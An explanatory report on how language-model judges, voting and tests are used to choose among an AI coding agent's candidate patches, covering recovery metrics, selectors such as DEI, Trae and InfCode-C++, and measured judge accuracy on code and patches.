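# Language models as voters: choosing among an AI agent's candidate outputs

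## What does it mean for language models to vote on an agent's outputs?

Language-model voting is a way to choose among several outputs that an AI agent has produced for the same task. A language model scores or compares the outputs, and its judgments count as votes. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell or a file editor. Developers sometimes run an agent several times on the same task and keep a single result, because the runs often end differently and one may succeed where another fails.

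Much of the research concerns software repair. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a bug report about astropy, a Python library for astronomy, in which the function `separability_matrix` gives wrong results for nested models. Suppose an agent attempts this repair ten times. Each attempt produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code repository meant to fix the bug, and a trajectory, which is the record of everything the agent did and saw. The ten patches are the candidates. Perhaps six of them fix the bug, but the agent's operator may submit only one.

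Running the project's own tests is not enough to establish whether a patch fixes the issue. Those tests check existing behaviour, as Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agentless*, and the issue is so new that no developer has yet written a test that triggers the bug. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories, reproduces this situation. It gives the agent the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, and holds back tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. These hidden tests determine whether the submitted patch counts as correct, and neither the agent nor whatever chooses among its patches can see them. An older benchmark, Defects4J, supplies bug-exposing tests with each bug. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, consider that setup further from what developers normally face.

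A judge is a language model that scores or compares candidates, while a selector is the whole procedure for choosing one. A selector may combine filters, tests and judges, or it may contain no judge.

### Measuring what a selector gains

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Oracle selection, in which an imaginary selector always picks the best candidate, would reach pass@k exactly, and no real selector working from the same candidates can beat it. At the other end, random choice has an expected success rate equal to the candidates' average pass@1.

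A selector's raw success rate says little without these two reference points. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, combines all three in a measure called recovery:

recovery = (selector − random choice) / (oracle − random choice)

If an agent writes ten patches for each of 100 bug reports, and 600 of the 1,000 patches are correct, random choice succeeds 60% of the time. If 80 of the reports have at least one correct patch, the oracle succeeds 80% of the time. A selector that submits a correct patch for 66 reports gains 6 of the possible 20 points over random choice, so its recovery is 30%. Of the 34 reports it fails on, 20 have no correct patch. A better selector could help only with the other 14, where a correct patch was available.

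Recovery is 0% for a selector that performs at chance and 100% for one that matches the oracle. It is negative for a selector that does worse than chance, which can happen when a judge systematically picks patches with a feature that is more common in wrong ones.

Published results span a wide range. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano attempt the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0%, eight attempts contained a correct patch for 79.0%, and their selector reached 76.4%. That is 9.4 points out of 12, a recovery of 78.3%. (Their 67.0% comes from a separate single run, which stands in for random choice among the eight.)

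In 2024, Zhang and colleagues worked with weaker models. Four open-source agents each solved between 78 and 82 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and together they solved 137. A selector with GPT-4o as the judge solved 103, recovering about 41% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection. Random choice is a slightly easy baseline when the candidates come from different agents, because an operator who already knew which agent was strongest could have solved 82 tasks without a judge.

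Quoting the selector's result as a share of the oracle's is also common, but it can make the selector look more effective than it is. The selector in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which runs tests written by several agents against one another's patches, solved 376 of 500 Python tasks. The oracle would have solved 408, so the selector reached about 92% of the ceiling. But the eight individual runs solved between 334 and 343 tasks each, so choosing among them at random would already have reached more than 80%. The selector recovered between 51% and 57% of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

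### The families of selection

Selectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Consensus voting ignores the content of the patches and needs no judge. It picks the candidate that occurs most often or most resembles the others. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey of 242 studies, note that this rewards whatever the underlying model is biased towards, so if an agent makes the same mistake in six runs out of ten, the six wrong patches will outvote the four correct ones.

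Judges read the candidates, and typically consider how well a patch meets the bug report, how small the change is, or whether it fits the diagnosed fault. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one candidate at a time, and the highest score wins. Ten candidates take ten calls, which can run in parallel. However, a 7 for one patch has to mean the same as a 7 for another. Candidates also often tie for the top score, and Landesberg's procedure then chooses among them at random. In pairwise judging, the judge decides only which of two candidates is better. This avoids the need for a common scale but takes more calls. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, although a knockout tournament needs only nine comparisons.

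A trained scoring model does the same job as a judge, but developers train it specifically for this, for instance on earlier attempts with known outcomes. A general-purpose judge works from instructions in a prompt. Jiang and colleagues treat trained scoring models as a separate group because developers can reuse them as a source of reward when training new agents.

A selector that uses execution can run the project's old tests to see whether a patch breaks anything, or run new tests that a model has written to reproduce the bug. The results give evidence that reading the code cannot, though the new tests may be wrong.

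Practical selectors mix these. The one in *Agentless* discards patches using tests and then counts the survivors.

The word "voting" adds some confusion of its own, since writers use it for three procedures:

- Several calls to one judge. Zhang and colleagues ask GPT-4o for ten scores per patch and average them.
- Several different judges. In MassGen, an open-source system, every agent tackles the full problem and the agents then vote on which answer is best.
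- Counting similar candidates. The "voters" are the attempts themselves, and no model gives an opinion on any of them.

The distinction affects how much confidence to place in the number of votes. Ten scores from one model may all rest on the same misunderstanding of the bug report. Ten matching patches may too, but in that case the misunderstanding arose earlier, when the agent wrote them.

In a related technique, described in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model chooses the agent's next action from several proposals at every turn. This report is about choosing among complete outputs after the agent has finished.

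### From counting patches to judging them

In this setting, researchers first chose outputs by consensus. In 2024, Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 40 patches per bug, filtered them with tests, and submitted the most common remaining patch, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. The system solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70. The same year, Zhang and colleagues had a language model act as a code reviewer and used its scores to choose which patch to submit.

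From 2025 on, agent systems regularly used language models as judges, often alongside majority voting. Jiang and colleagues cite ten works that rerank patches by majority vote and eight that use a language model as judge, with two works in both lists. In TRAE, one system they describe, a model reviews the code before the vote. They see such hybrids as a move from a single scoring rule to selection in stages. Trained scorers and tournaments between summaries of whole attempts also appear in this period.

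### Automatic choice in coding products

Coding products now offer parallel attempts as a standard feature. Whether they also choose among the attempts varies, and has changed over time.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, is the best-documented case. Version 2.0, released in October 2025, could run up to eight agents on a single prompt, according to Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. Version 2.2, released in December, added an automatic judge that evaluated every solution once all the agents had finished, marked one as the winner and explained the choice in a comment. A staff member told users that the judge analysed the logic of each solution and explored the codebase to confirm that it was correct, but did not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost. The judge therefore did not favour small changes for their own sake, as some selectors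 do.

Cursor soon replaced the dedicated judge with a parent agent, in Cursor 3 (April 2026). The parent agent starts one agent per model, waits for all of them and comments on the results, and the user can then pick one or ask for several to be merged. Gomes (2026), a Cursor engineer, says in the talk *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill* that the change was mainly about maintenance, since a prompt of around 40 lines replaced perhaps 4,000 lines of code. Gomes also says the judging improved, because the parent agent has richer context about what the other agents did. The final decision went back to the user, who applies the winner because the command "compares runs only" (Cursor's *Worktrees*).

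OpenAI's Codex has left the choice to people from the start. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a forum post, quotes the company's 2025 announcement, which said the feature helps users explore solutions and "pick the best approach". According to OpenAI's *Command line options*, Codex makes one attempt by default and four at most.

Anthropic goes further towards automation. *A harness for every task* (June 2026) describes a "tournament" that the company's Claude Code agent can set up, though only on request. Several agents attempt the same task by different approaches, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. According to the article, such workflows can use significantly more tokens, and most traditional coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers.

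Some smaller tools automate the choice completely. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* describes a selector for tasks tagged as complex or ambiguous. The selector combines test results, code-style checks, the size of the change and a judge's score to pick a winner, then merges it into the project and deletes the losing candidates' working copies. A selector error does more harm there than in Cursor, where a person still sees the alternatives.

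### Stable verdicts and right verdicts

A judge's verdict can fail in two ways. It may be unstable, meaning that the judge changes its answer when shown the same two patches again, perhaps in the opposite order. Or the judge may give the same answer every time, but the hidden tests contradict it. For example, a judge that always preferred the shorter patch would be stable, but it would be right only when the shorter patch was correct.

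Repeating the vote helps with the first problem but not necessarily the second. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that it works when a judge, given one correct and one incorrect candidate, picks the correct one with probability at least 1/2 + σ, where σ (sigma) is greater than zero. If the majority of r independent votes decides the result, the probability of error is at most exp(−2rσ²). This bound shrinks towards zero as r grows, so even a weak judge becomes reliable with enough votes.

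The benefit of voting depends on σ being positive and on the votes being independent. If a judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three votes is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98%. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 35% and 2%, because adding votes makes the verdict more consistent but also more likely to be wrong.

Producing more candidates does not supply the missing information either. Sunkaraneni and colleagues construct a simple case in which all options but one are sound and nothing reveals which one is faulty. Sampling from these options produces many sound candidates, but a selector with no information about which option is faulty cannot reliably do better than chance at telling it from the others. They call the presence of a good candidate "coverage" and the ability to recognise it "identifiability", and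 an agent can have high coverage without any identifiability.

Stability is easier for a user to check than correctness. Testing stability takes only a few repeated calls with the candidates in a different order. Testing correctness requires tasks whose answers are already known, and even the hidden tests are an imperfect standard. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that patches can pass every validation test and still behave differently from the developers' fix, because the tests cover only part of what the code does.

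## How does a voting selector work, step by step?

InfCode-C++ (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a system that repairs C++ code using three agents. The Reproducer Agent turns the bug report into a test that fails on the unrepaired code. The Patch Agent looks for the faulty part of the repository and writes ten candidate patches. The Selector Agent then chooses one of them, ending with a vote on three criteria: how well a patch matches the bug report, how small it is, and whether it is consistent with the diagnosed fault.

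### From ten patches to one

The Selector Agent first strips out edits that cannot affect how the program behaves, such as changes to comments or formatting, and merges patches that do the same thing in slightly different code. If four of the ten patches are equivalent, only one goes forward. This keeps the judge from scoring the same repair four times, but it also discards the number of copies, which consensus voting relies on as evidence.

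The Selector Agent then applies each remaining patch to the repository and runs the reproducing test, along with extra tests that it writes. It discards any patch that fails one of them, so a single mistaken test can eliminate a correct patch. The reproducing test is often missing, because the Reproducer Agent built one for fewer than three in ten issues.

If more than one patch survives, a language model scores each of them on the three criteria, and the highest score wins:

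p_final = arg max VoteScore(pᵢ, D), over all pᵢ in P_valid

Here P_valid is the set of patches that passed the tests, D is the bug report, and "arg max" means the patch with the highest score. This is pointwise judging. Dong and colleagues do not specify a scale for the score, weights for the three criteria, how many votes the model casts, or what happens in a tie. The formula omits the fault's location, although the third criterion depends on it.

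The missing weights could change the result. Suppose two patches remain and the judge rates each criterion out of ten. Patch A gets 9 for alignment with the bug report, 5 for minimality and 8 for consistency, while patch B gets 7, 8 and 8. With equal weights, B wins 23 to 22. If alignment counts double, A wins 31 to 30.

The paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, has a different final step. It contains no vote at all, and picks the surviving patch with the lowest complexity:

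p_final = arg min Complexity(pᵢ), over all pᵢ in P_valid

Dong and colleagues do not define complexity. If it means the amount of changed code, the smaller patch always wins, however poorly it matches the bug report. The text and Algorithm 1 also filter patches with different tests. Both use the reproducing test, but the text adds newly written tests, while Algorithm 1 adds the project's existing regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works. When no patch survives, Algorithm 1 reports failure, a case the text does not cover.

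The paper's account of its experimental setup includes a vote, as in the text, and regression tests, as in the algorithm, and it mentions no model calls for writing extra tests. The experiments therefore probably used a vote, though the paper does not make this certain. The team's public code repository adds little. Its README, Tokfinity's *InfCode*, covers a related system for Python and describes the patch selector in two short sentences, with no weights or scale.

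### What the selector added

Dong and colleagues tested InfCode-C++ on 129 real issues from five C++ libraries, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. The full system resolved 33 issues (25.58%). Without the Selector Agent, it resolved 29 (22.48%).

A difference of four issues is weak evidence. Even if the full system solved the same 29 issues plus four more, the difference could be due to chance. When two equally good systems differ on four issues, one of them will solve all four about one time in eight.

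The ablation also reveals little about the vote's effect, because removing the Selector Agent removes the pruning, the tests and the vote together. Martinez and Franch, in their study of 80 repair systems, treat verifying patches and ranking them as separate phases. Dong and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the pruning and the tests but chooses among the remaining candidates at random, which they would have needed to isolate the vote. They also do not explain how the system without a selector chose its patch. Because they do not report how many issues had at least one correct candidate, it is unknown how often the selector chose a correct candidate when there was one.

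Finding the fault seems to have mattered more than choosing the patch. InfCode-C++ resolved 22 issues without its tool for searching the code by structure, 11 fewer than with it.

The related Python system gained more from selection. *InfCode* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with DeepSeek-V3 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, where it resolved 121 tasks with the selection stage and 97 without it. The selector compares patches on criteria such as functional correctness and test coverage, and may run them. This ablation also removes the whole selection stage at once.

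### Trae: consensus first, then a vote

The developers of Trae, ByteDance's AI code editor, built their selector after a simpler one failed to scale. The earlier selector discarded patches that failed regression tests, then had OpenAI's o1 choose among the rest (Gao and Tian, 2025, *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified*). It worked best with five or six candidates. With eight or nine, it did worse than with three or four, even though the share of tasks with a correct candidate kept rising.

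The replacement, from May 2025, uses candidates written by three different models. It has four steps:

1. A tester agent finds existing tests that are relevant to the issue and discards the patches that fail them. If every patch fails, it keeps them all, on the grounds that a correct repair sometimes has to change what an old test expects.
2. The selector applies each remaining patch and converts the resulting code into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure that ignores layout. It also removes comments. Patches with identical trees form a group, and the largest group becomes the favourite.
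3. A selector agent checks the favourite. It can read the repository and run commands, and if it is satisfied, the favourite wins without a vote.
4. If the agent is unsure, the selector drops the favourite's special status and reduces each group to a single patch. Several selector agents then each choose one, and the patch with the most votes wins. If the votes are spread evenly, the selector adds more rounds.

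Suppose eight of ten patches pass the tests and fall into groups of four, two, one and one. The group of four is the favourite. If the check leaves doubts, the vote is between four distinct patches, and the favourite's extra copies no longer count. Consensus therefore only nominates a patch, and a judge can overrule it. (A 2026 design by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, goes the other way, using no tests or judges when it chooses and building the final patch from edits that several candidates share.)

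This version of Trae solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Single attempts by the strongest of its three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved between 60.6% and 62.6%. Gao and Tian report no ablation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests, the consensus check or the vote.

Two months later the developers published a revised selector in *Trae Agent* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2025). It drops the shortcut for the favourite. It first removes duplicates, then runs the regression tests, and always lets selector agents decide among the remaining patches. Each selector agent can read the code, write tests and run them, for up to 30 rounds. There are as many votes as there were original candidates, but voting stops early if the first half all agree. With ten candidates, five identical votes are enough to stop, since the other five could at most produce a tie. The selector breaks ties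 at random.

Across 20,000 patches, the regression tests removed only 2,231 of the 8,839 wrong ones (about 25%), but they also discarded only 737 of the 11,161 correct ones (about 7%). The selector agents therefore still have to distinguish most of the wrong patches from the correct ones.

### DEI: a code review with a score

DEI, the selector that Zhang and colleagues built in 2024, uses GPT-4o as a judge to review patches one at a time, without running tests. For each patch, GPT-4o receives the bug report, the code before and after the patch, and other parts of the repository that an agent has marked as relevant.

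Before scoring a patch, the judge must write out its reasoning in a fixed order. It explains the issue, the relevant code and each edit, then considers whether the patch changes the right function, whether it causes new problems and whether it fixes the bug. The prompt sets a scale from 0 to 10, with −1 for an invalid patch. A patch to the wrong function gets 0. The judge deducts two points if the patch introduces new issues, and one for each contradiction with the relevant code. According to the prompt, the score should "only be about the correctness of the patch", so DEI, unlike InfCode-C++, gives no credit for keeping the change small.

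In one published example, Django, a Python web framework, refused to filter a database query because a user's model had a field named `filterable`, which clashed with an internal setting of the same name. One candidate replaced the error with a warning. The judge scored it 4 and wrote that it avoided the error without dealing with its cause. Another candidate, which was correct, exempted database models from the check and scored 9.

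Removing the written explanations lowered the share of tasks DEI solved by 0.3 to 3 percentage points, depending on the group of candidates. DEI normally averages ten scores per patch, but in three of four groups, choosing by a single score was still much better than choosing at random.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 20 cases in which DEI chose a wrong patch over a correct one. In 15 of them, the judge had marked down the correct patch for conflicting with existing code, though often there was no conflict. When it overrated the wrong patch, its most common mistake, made in 10 cases, was to explain incorrectly what the patch did. It was better at recognising whether a patch changed the right place.

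### How much did DEI recover?

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results with three figures drawn from two groups of agents. The agents solved 26.6% of tasks on average, DEI raised this to 34.3%, and an oracle would have reached 54.3%. Both groups average 26.6%, but the 34.3% comes from the four open-source agents, where recovery was about 41%. The 54.3% comes from a group of ten agents, for which DEI reached 35.7%. Putting the three figures into the recovery formula gives 28%, which is not the recovery for either group.

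The abstract also reports a 25% improvement, but that is relative to the best single agent in the group of four, not to random choice. Zhang and colleagues applied DEI to ten runs of each of three agents as well, which gives five recovery figures in total, all with GPT-4o as the judge on SWE-bench Lite:

| Candidates | Random choice | DEI | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 26.6% | 34.3% | 45.7% | 41% |
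| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% | 33% |
| Ten runs of Agentless | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 39% |
| Ten runs of Aider | 21.7% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 18% |
| Ten runs of Moatless | 15.9% | 26.3% | 35.3% | 54% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DEI helps more when the candidates come from different agents, but the table only partly supports this. Ten different agents have by far the highest ceiling, but DEI recovered a larger share of the available gain from repeated runs of Agentless and Moatless. For Moatless, the gain was also larger in percentage points. Mixing agents makes it more likely that a correct patch exists, but does not seem to make it easier to recognise.

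Predicting the best agent in advance worked less well than choosing among finished patches. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to pick one of the four open-source agents from the bug report, with or without the repository's file structure. The agents picked this way solved 25.6% and 27.0% of tasks, about the same as agents picked at random. DEI, which chooses among the finished patches, solved 33.3%.

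### Three selectors on the same patches

The results for InfCode-C++, Trae and DEI come from different benchmarks, models and numbers of candidates, so they can't be used to determine which design is best. *Trae Agent* makes a fairer comparison between Trae's revised selector, DEI and a selector from the company Augment. All three used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and chose among the same three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. In Augment's selector, the judge sees all the candidates in one prompt and picks the one that best matches the bug report. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with recovery in brackets.

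| Patches written by | Random choice | Oracle | DEI | Augment | Trae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.5% (1%) | 55.4% (16%) | 62.3% (69%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% (12%) | 63.1% (21%) | 66.4% (58%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% (15%) | 54.9% (30%) | 59.0% (66%) |
| One patch from each | 56.3% | 73.4% | 55.9% (−3%) | 58.9% (15%) | 65.7% (55%) |

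DEI did much worse here than in its own evaluation, and on the mixed patches it was slightly worse than random choice. One possible reason is that the agents of 2025 were stronger than those of 2024, so their wrong patches may have been harder to spot. Another is that Trae's developers ran the comparison themselves, and their description of DEI does not mention averaging ten scores.

Part of Trae's lead comes from the steps before the vote. When the developers gave Augment's selector the same duplicate removal and regression tests, it closed about two-fifths of the gap on average. Mixing models again raised the oracle figure, the best any selector could do, this time by 3.4 points over Claude's patches alone, but Trae solved slightly fewer tasks with the mixed patches.

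Trae's ablation, unlike InfCode-C++'s, isolates the effect of voting. With one selector agent instead of several, Trae's solve rate fell by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on which models wrote the patches, and the average fell from 63.3% to 60.8%. Replacing the selector agents with Augment's prompt, while keeping the earlier filters, gave almost the same average, 60.9%. One agent that could explore the repository and run tests was therefore no better than one that only read the patches, and the advantage appeared only when several such agents voted. The developers did not test repeated votes with Augment's much cheaper prompt, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

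## How often do judges recognise correct code?

Researchers measure a judge separately from the rest of a selector by showing it one correct and one incorrect answer to the same task and counting how often it picks the correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The best judges of 2025 scored about 80% on contest problems. Four judges tested in 2026 on patches to real repositories scored between 55% and 74% when they had no reference solution and could not run code.

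### Contest problems

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers. The pairs come from programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and they cover three tasks:

- Code generation (2,103 pairs). The judge compares two programs written for the same problem.
- Code repair (2,409 pairs). The judge also sees a faulty program with its error message, and compares two attempts to fix it.
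- Test writing (840 pairs). The judge compares two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose output is right.

Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests. The judges did not run any code. The prompt told general-purpose judges to write their own solution and then choose one of the two answers, with no ties allowed. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two orders, because swapping the answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

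The table gives the accuracy of eight of the judges. A "thinking" model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking | 82% | 85% | 79% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinking | 79% | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | Thinking | 77% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 71% | 72% | 54% | 66% |
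| RM-R1-32B | Thinking, trained to judge | 66% | 64% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-thinking | 58% | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| Prometheus-14B | Non-thinking, trained to judge | 59% | 63% | 49% | 57% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Non-thinking, trained to score code | 58% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

All nine non-thinking judges averaged below 60%, and all 17 thinking judges averaged above 62%. Size mattered much less. Self-Taught, a non-thinking model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained to judge, averaged 56%, which was lower than the small thinking model Qwen3-8B. Training a thinking model to judge did not reliably help either. RM-R1-32B averaged five points less than the model its developers started from.

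The benchmark also sorts its pairs into easy, medium and hard. On hard code-generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43%, which is worse than guessing. These scores are low partly because a pair counts as hard if few of the strongest judges got it right. Even judges that guessed at random would score below 50% on the pairs that most of them got wrong. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the effect, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was presumably too weak to be used in the sorting, also scored 43% on the hard pairs, so different judges seem to find some of the same wrong answers convincing.

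Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. Twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang, Chen and colleagues note that the errors of advanced models are often subtle. The problems also differ, because the benchmark includes a problem only if the model writing the answers sometimes solved it and sometimes failed, and these tend to be harder problems when the model is stronger.

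A selector usually has more than two candidates to choose from. In a stricter test, the judge chose among five answers to each problem and succeeded only if it preferred a correct answer to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers but only 42% on its own answers. All 17 judges in this test did worse on the Gemini answers (Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 73% to 44%), so Gemini's lower score on its own answers does not alone show self-preference.

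The 42% also does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro would choose badly from its own five answers. In this test, a correct answer fails if it loses to even one wrong answer, whereas a selector succeeds if any correct answer ranks first. Based on the number of correct answers to each problem, picking at random would have succeeded on between 61% and 65% of the Gemini problems, but that figure is not comparable with the 42%.

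All of these results come from pairwise judging. When ten of the judges instead scored each program separately, from 1 to 5, they gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs, and most judges tied about half. When the scores differed, they often favoured the correct program. QwQ-32B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in only 7%. But if its ties were settled by coin flip, it would be right about 69% of the time, versus 77% when it compared the programs directly. By the same calculation, pairwise judging was more accurate for all ten judges, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

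Changing what the judge read made less difference. Removing the comments from the programs lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Showing the writer's full response, including any explanation, instead of only the code raised accuracy by about one point, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 1.5 points.

### Patches with a reference solution

Contest problems have precise requirements, and each answer is a complete program. A patch may change only a few lines of a large repository, so whether it works can depend on code that the judge is not given. The best results on patches come from judges that are given a known correct solution, which no selector would have.

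*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Judge, a system that uses GPT-4o mini to score an answer in several ways and averages the scores. Different prompts have the model rate the answer's correctness directly, reconsider its first score, compare the answer with the reference solution, write tests and predict whether the answer would pass them, or check that the answer has the key properties of the reference. For each dataset, SWE-Judge tries 57 combinations of these prompts on ten examples with known scores and keeps the best one.

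On 189 patches from automatic repair tools, SWE-Judge's scores had a correlation of 0.775 with developers' ratings, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the same model with a one-line prompt. SWE-Judge's correlation dropped to 0.61 without the step that picks the best combination. SWE-Judge also agreed with individual developers slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.67 against 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement).

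These patches come from a dataset published in 2019, so language-model agents did not write them. The correlation between SWE-Judge's scores and actual test results fell from 0.75 on introductory Python problems to 0.43 on competition-level ones. A selector could not use SWE-Judge in this form because it requires a correct solution, and an operator who already had one would not need to choose a patch.

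In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) also gave the judge the developers' fix and asked whether an agent's patch would produce the same test results. They used 200 patches, half of them correct. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time in a single call that showed it only the issue and the two patches. Letting it explore the repository and read the hidden tests, without running them, made almost no difference (87%). Accuracy rose to 93% when it also had to fill in a template tracing what each test would do under each patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from the template, improving from 84.5% to 91.5%.

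For example, the tracing exposed a bug in a Django patch that called a function named `format` on a year. Without the template, the judge treated this as Python's built-in function and concluded that the patch worked. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that Django's own `format` function had replaced the built-in one in that file and would crash when given a number.

The template has limits. On 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra chose to be difficult, it raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, but the judge needed nearly three times as many steps. In about half of the remaining errors, it missed a difference between a patch that passed the tests and one that failed. (In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a judge of Linux kernel patches reached a similar level, matching people's comparisons of agents' patches with the developers' fixes about 90% of the time.)

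### Patches without a reference solution

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, gave judges a task much closer to a selector's. For each of 360 issues from Python repositories, they found two patches written by the same agent, OpenHands running the model Qwen3-Coder. One patch had passed the hidden tests and the other had failed. The judges had no tools, and they saw the issue, the patch and up to 40 lines of code on either side of each edit. They estimated the probability that each patch would fail, and the patch with the lower estimate counted as the judge's choice. A tie earned half a point.

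On the 200 issues that the researchers kept for the final test, accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Correct patch chosen | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 73.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | 63.5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 54.5% | 9% |

Random choice succeeds half the time here and an oracle always succeeds, so recovery is easy to calculate. Two models released in 2026 did only slightly better than random choice.

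Pairwise judging did not help GPT-5.5, which scored 73.0% when it saw both patches in one prompt. One likely reason is that its probability estimates tied on only 9% of issues, so it had much less to gain from a direct comparison than the judges that scored contest programs from 1 to 5.

Pair accuracy does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. Li collected patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues from 35 public versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that can run on many models. In September 2026, three judges read each issue with one patch at a time and decided whether the patch resolved it. The table gives the median error rates across the 35 versions.

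| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

All three judges recognised most of the correct patches, but two of them also accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Most of these errors were systematic. When Li later resubmitted some of the same patches, the judges repeated their earlier verdict about 90% of the time.

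These rates can be turned into a rough pair accuracy. Suppose a judge gives a verdict on one correct and one wrong patch, and the selector submits the one that the judge accepts, or chooses at random if both get the same verdict. If the judge's errors on the two patches are independent, then:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of correct patches accepted − share of wrong patches accepted)

For GPT-6 Sol this gives ½ + ½ × (0.778 − 0.400), or about 69%. Gemini 3.5 Flash would score 62% and GPT-5 mini 60%. All three fall within the range that Kudum and colleagues measured directly. The true figures could be higher or lower, because an agent's correct and wrong patches always come from different issues in Li's data.

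The judges were much more likely to accept wrong patches from stronger agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the wrong patches from one version of mini-SWE-agent and 69% of those from another. Even on the same issues, the judges' acceptance rate for wrong patches was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the versions than for the weaker half. Their acceptance rate for correct patches was also higher for the stronger half, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling those versions' correct patches from wrong ones. Li found the same pattern among eight versions of OpenHands, and it matches the judges' poor results on Gemini 2.5 Pro's contest programs.

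Judges also made more mistakes on issues that few agents could solve. Li estimates that judges were 38 to 48 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong patch for an issue that no other version had solved than for one that every other version had solved. This is a problem for selectors because most candidates for such issues are likely to be wrong.

Like comments in contest programs, the agent's closing message had little effect on the judges. Adding it to the prompt changed the share of wrong patches each judge accepted by less than two percentage points.

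### Could the tests be wrong instead?

Some apparent errors by judges may be errors in the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that about one in five patches that had previously passed now failed. A judge that rejected one of those patches would have been right but marked wrong under the original tests.

Li checked for faulty tests by having GPT-5.5 re-examine a sample of patches. GPT-5.5 could see the developers' fix and the tests, but not the test results. It disputed the test result for 49% of the patches that had passed but that most of the judges had rejected, and for 23% of those that had failed but that most of the judges had accepted. Adjusting for these disputes lowered the average share of wrong patches accepted by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so faulty tests do not seem to explain most of the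 judges' leniency. But GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the judges, and no human reviewer had checked the patches.

### What has improved since 2025?

Thinking models brought the clearest improvement. Earlier judges barely beat chance on contest problems, while the best thinking models were right four times out of five. Structured checking has also helped when a reference solution is available.

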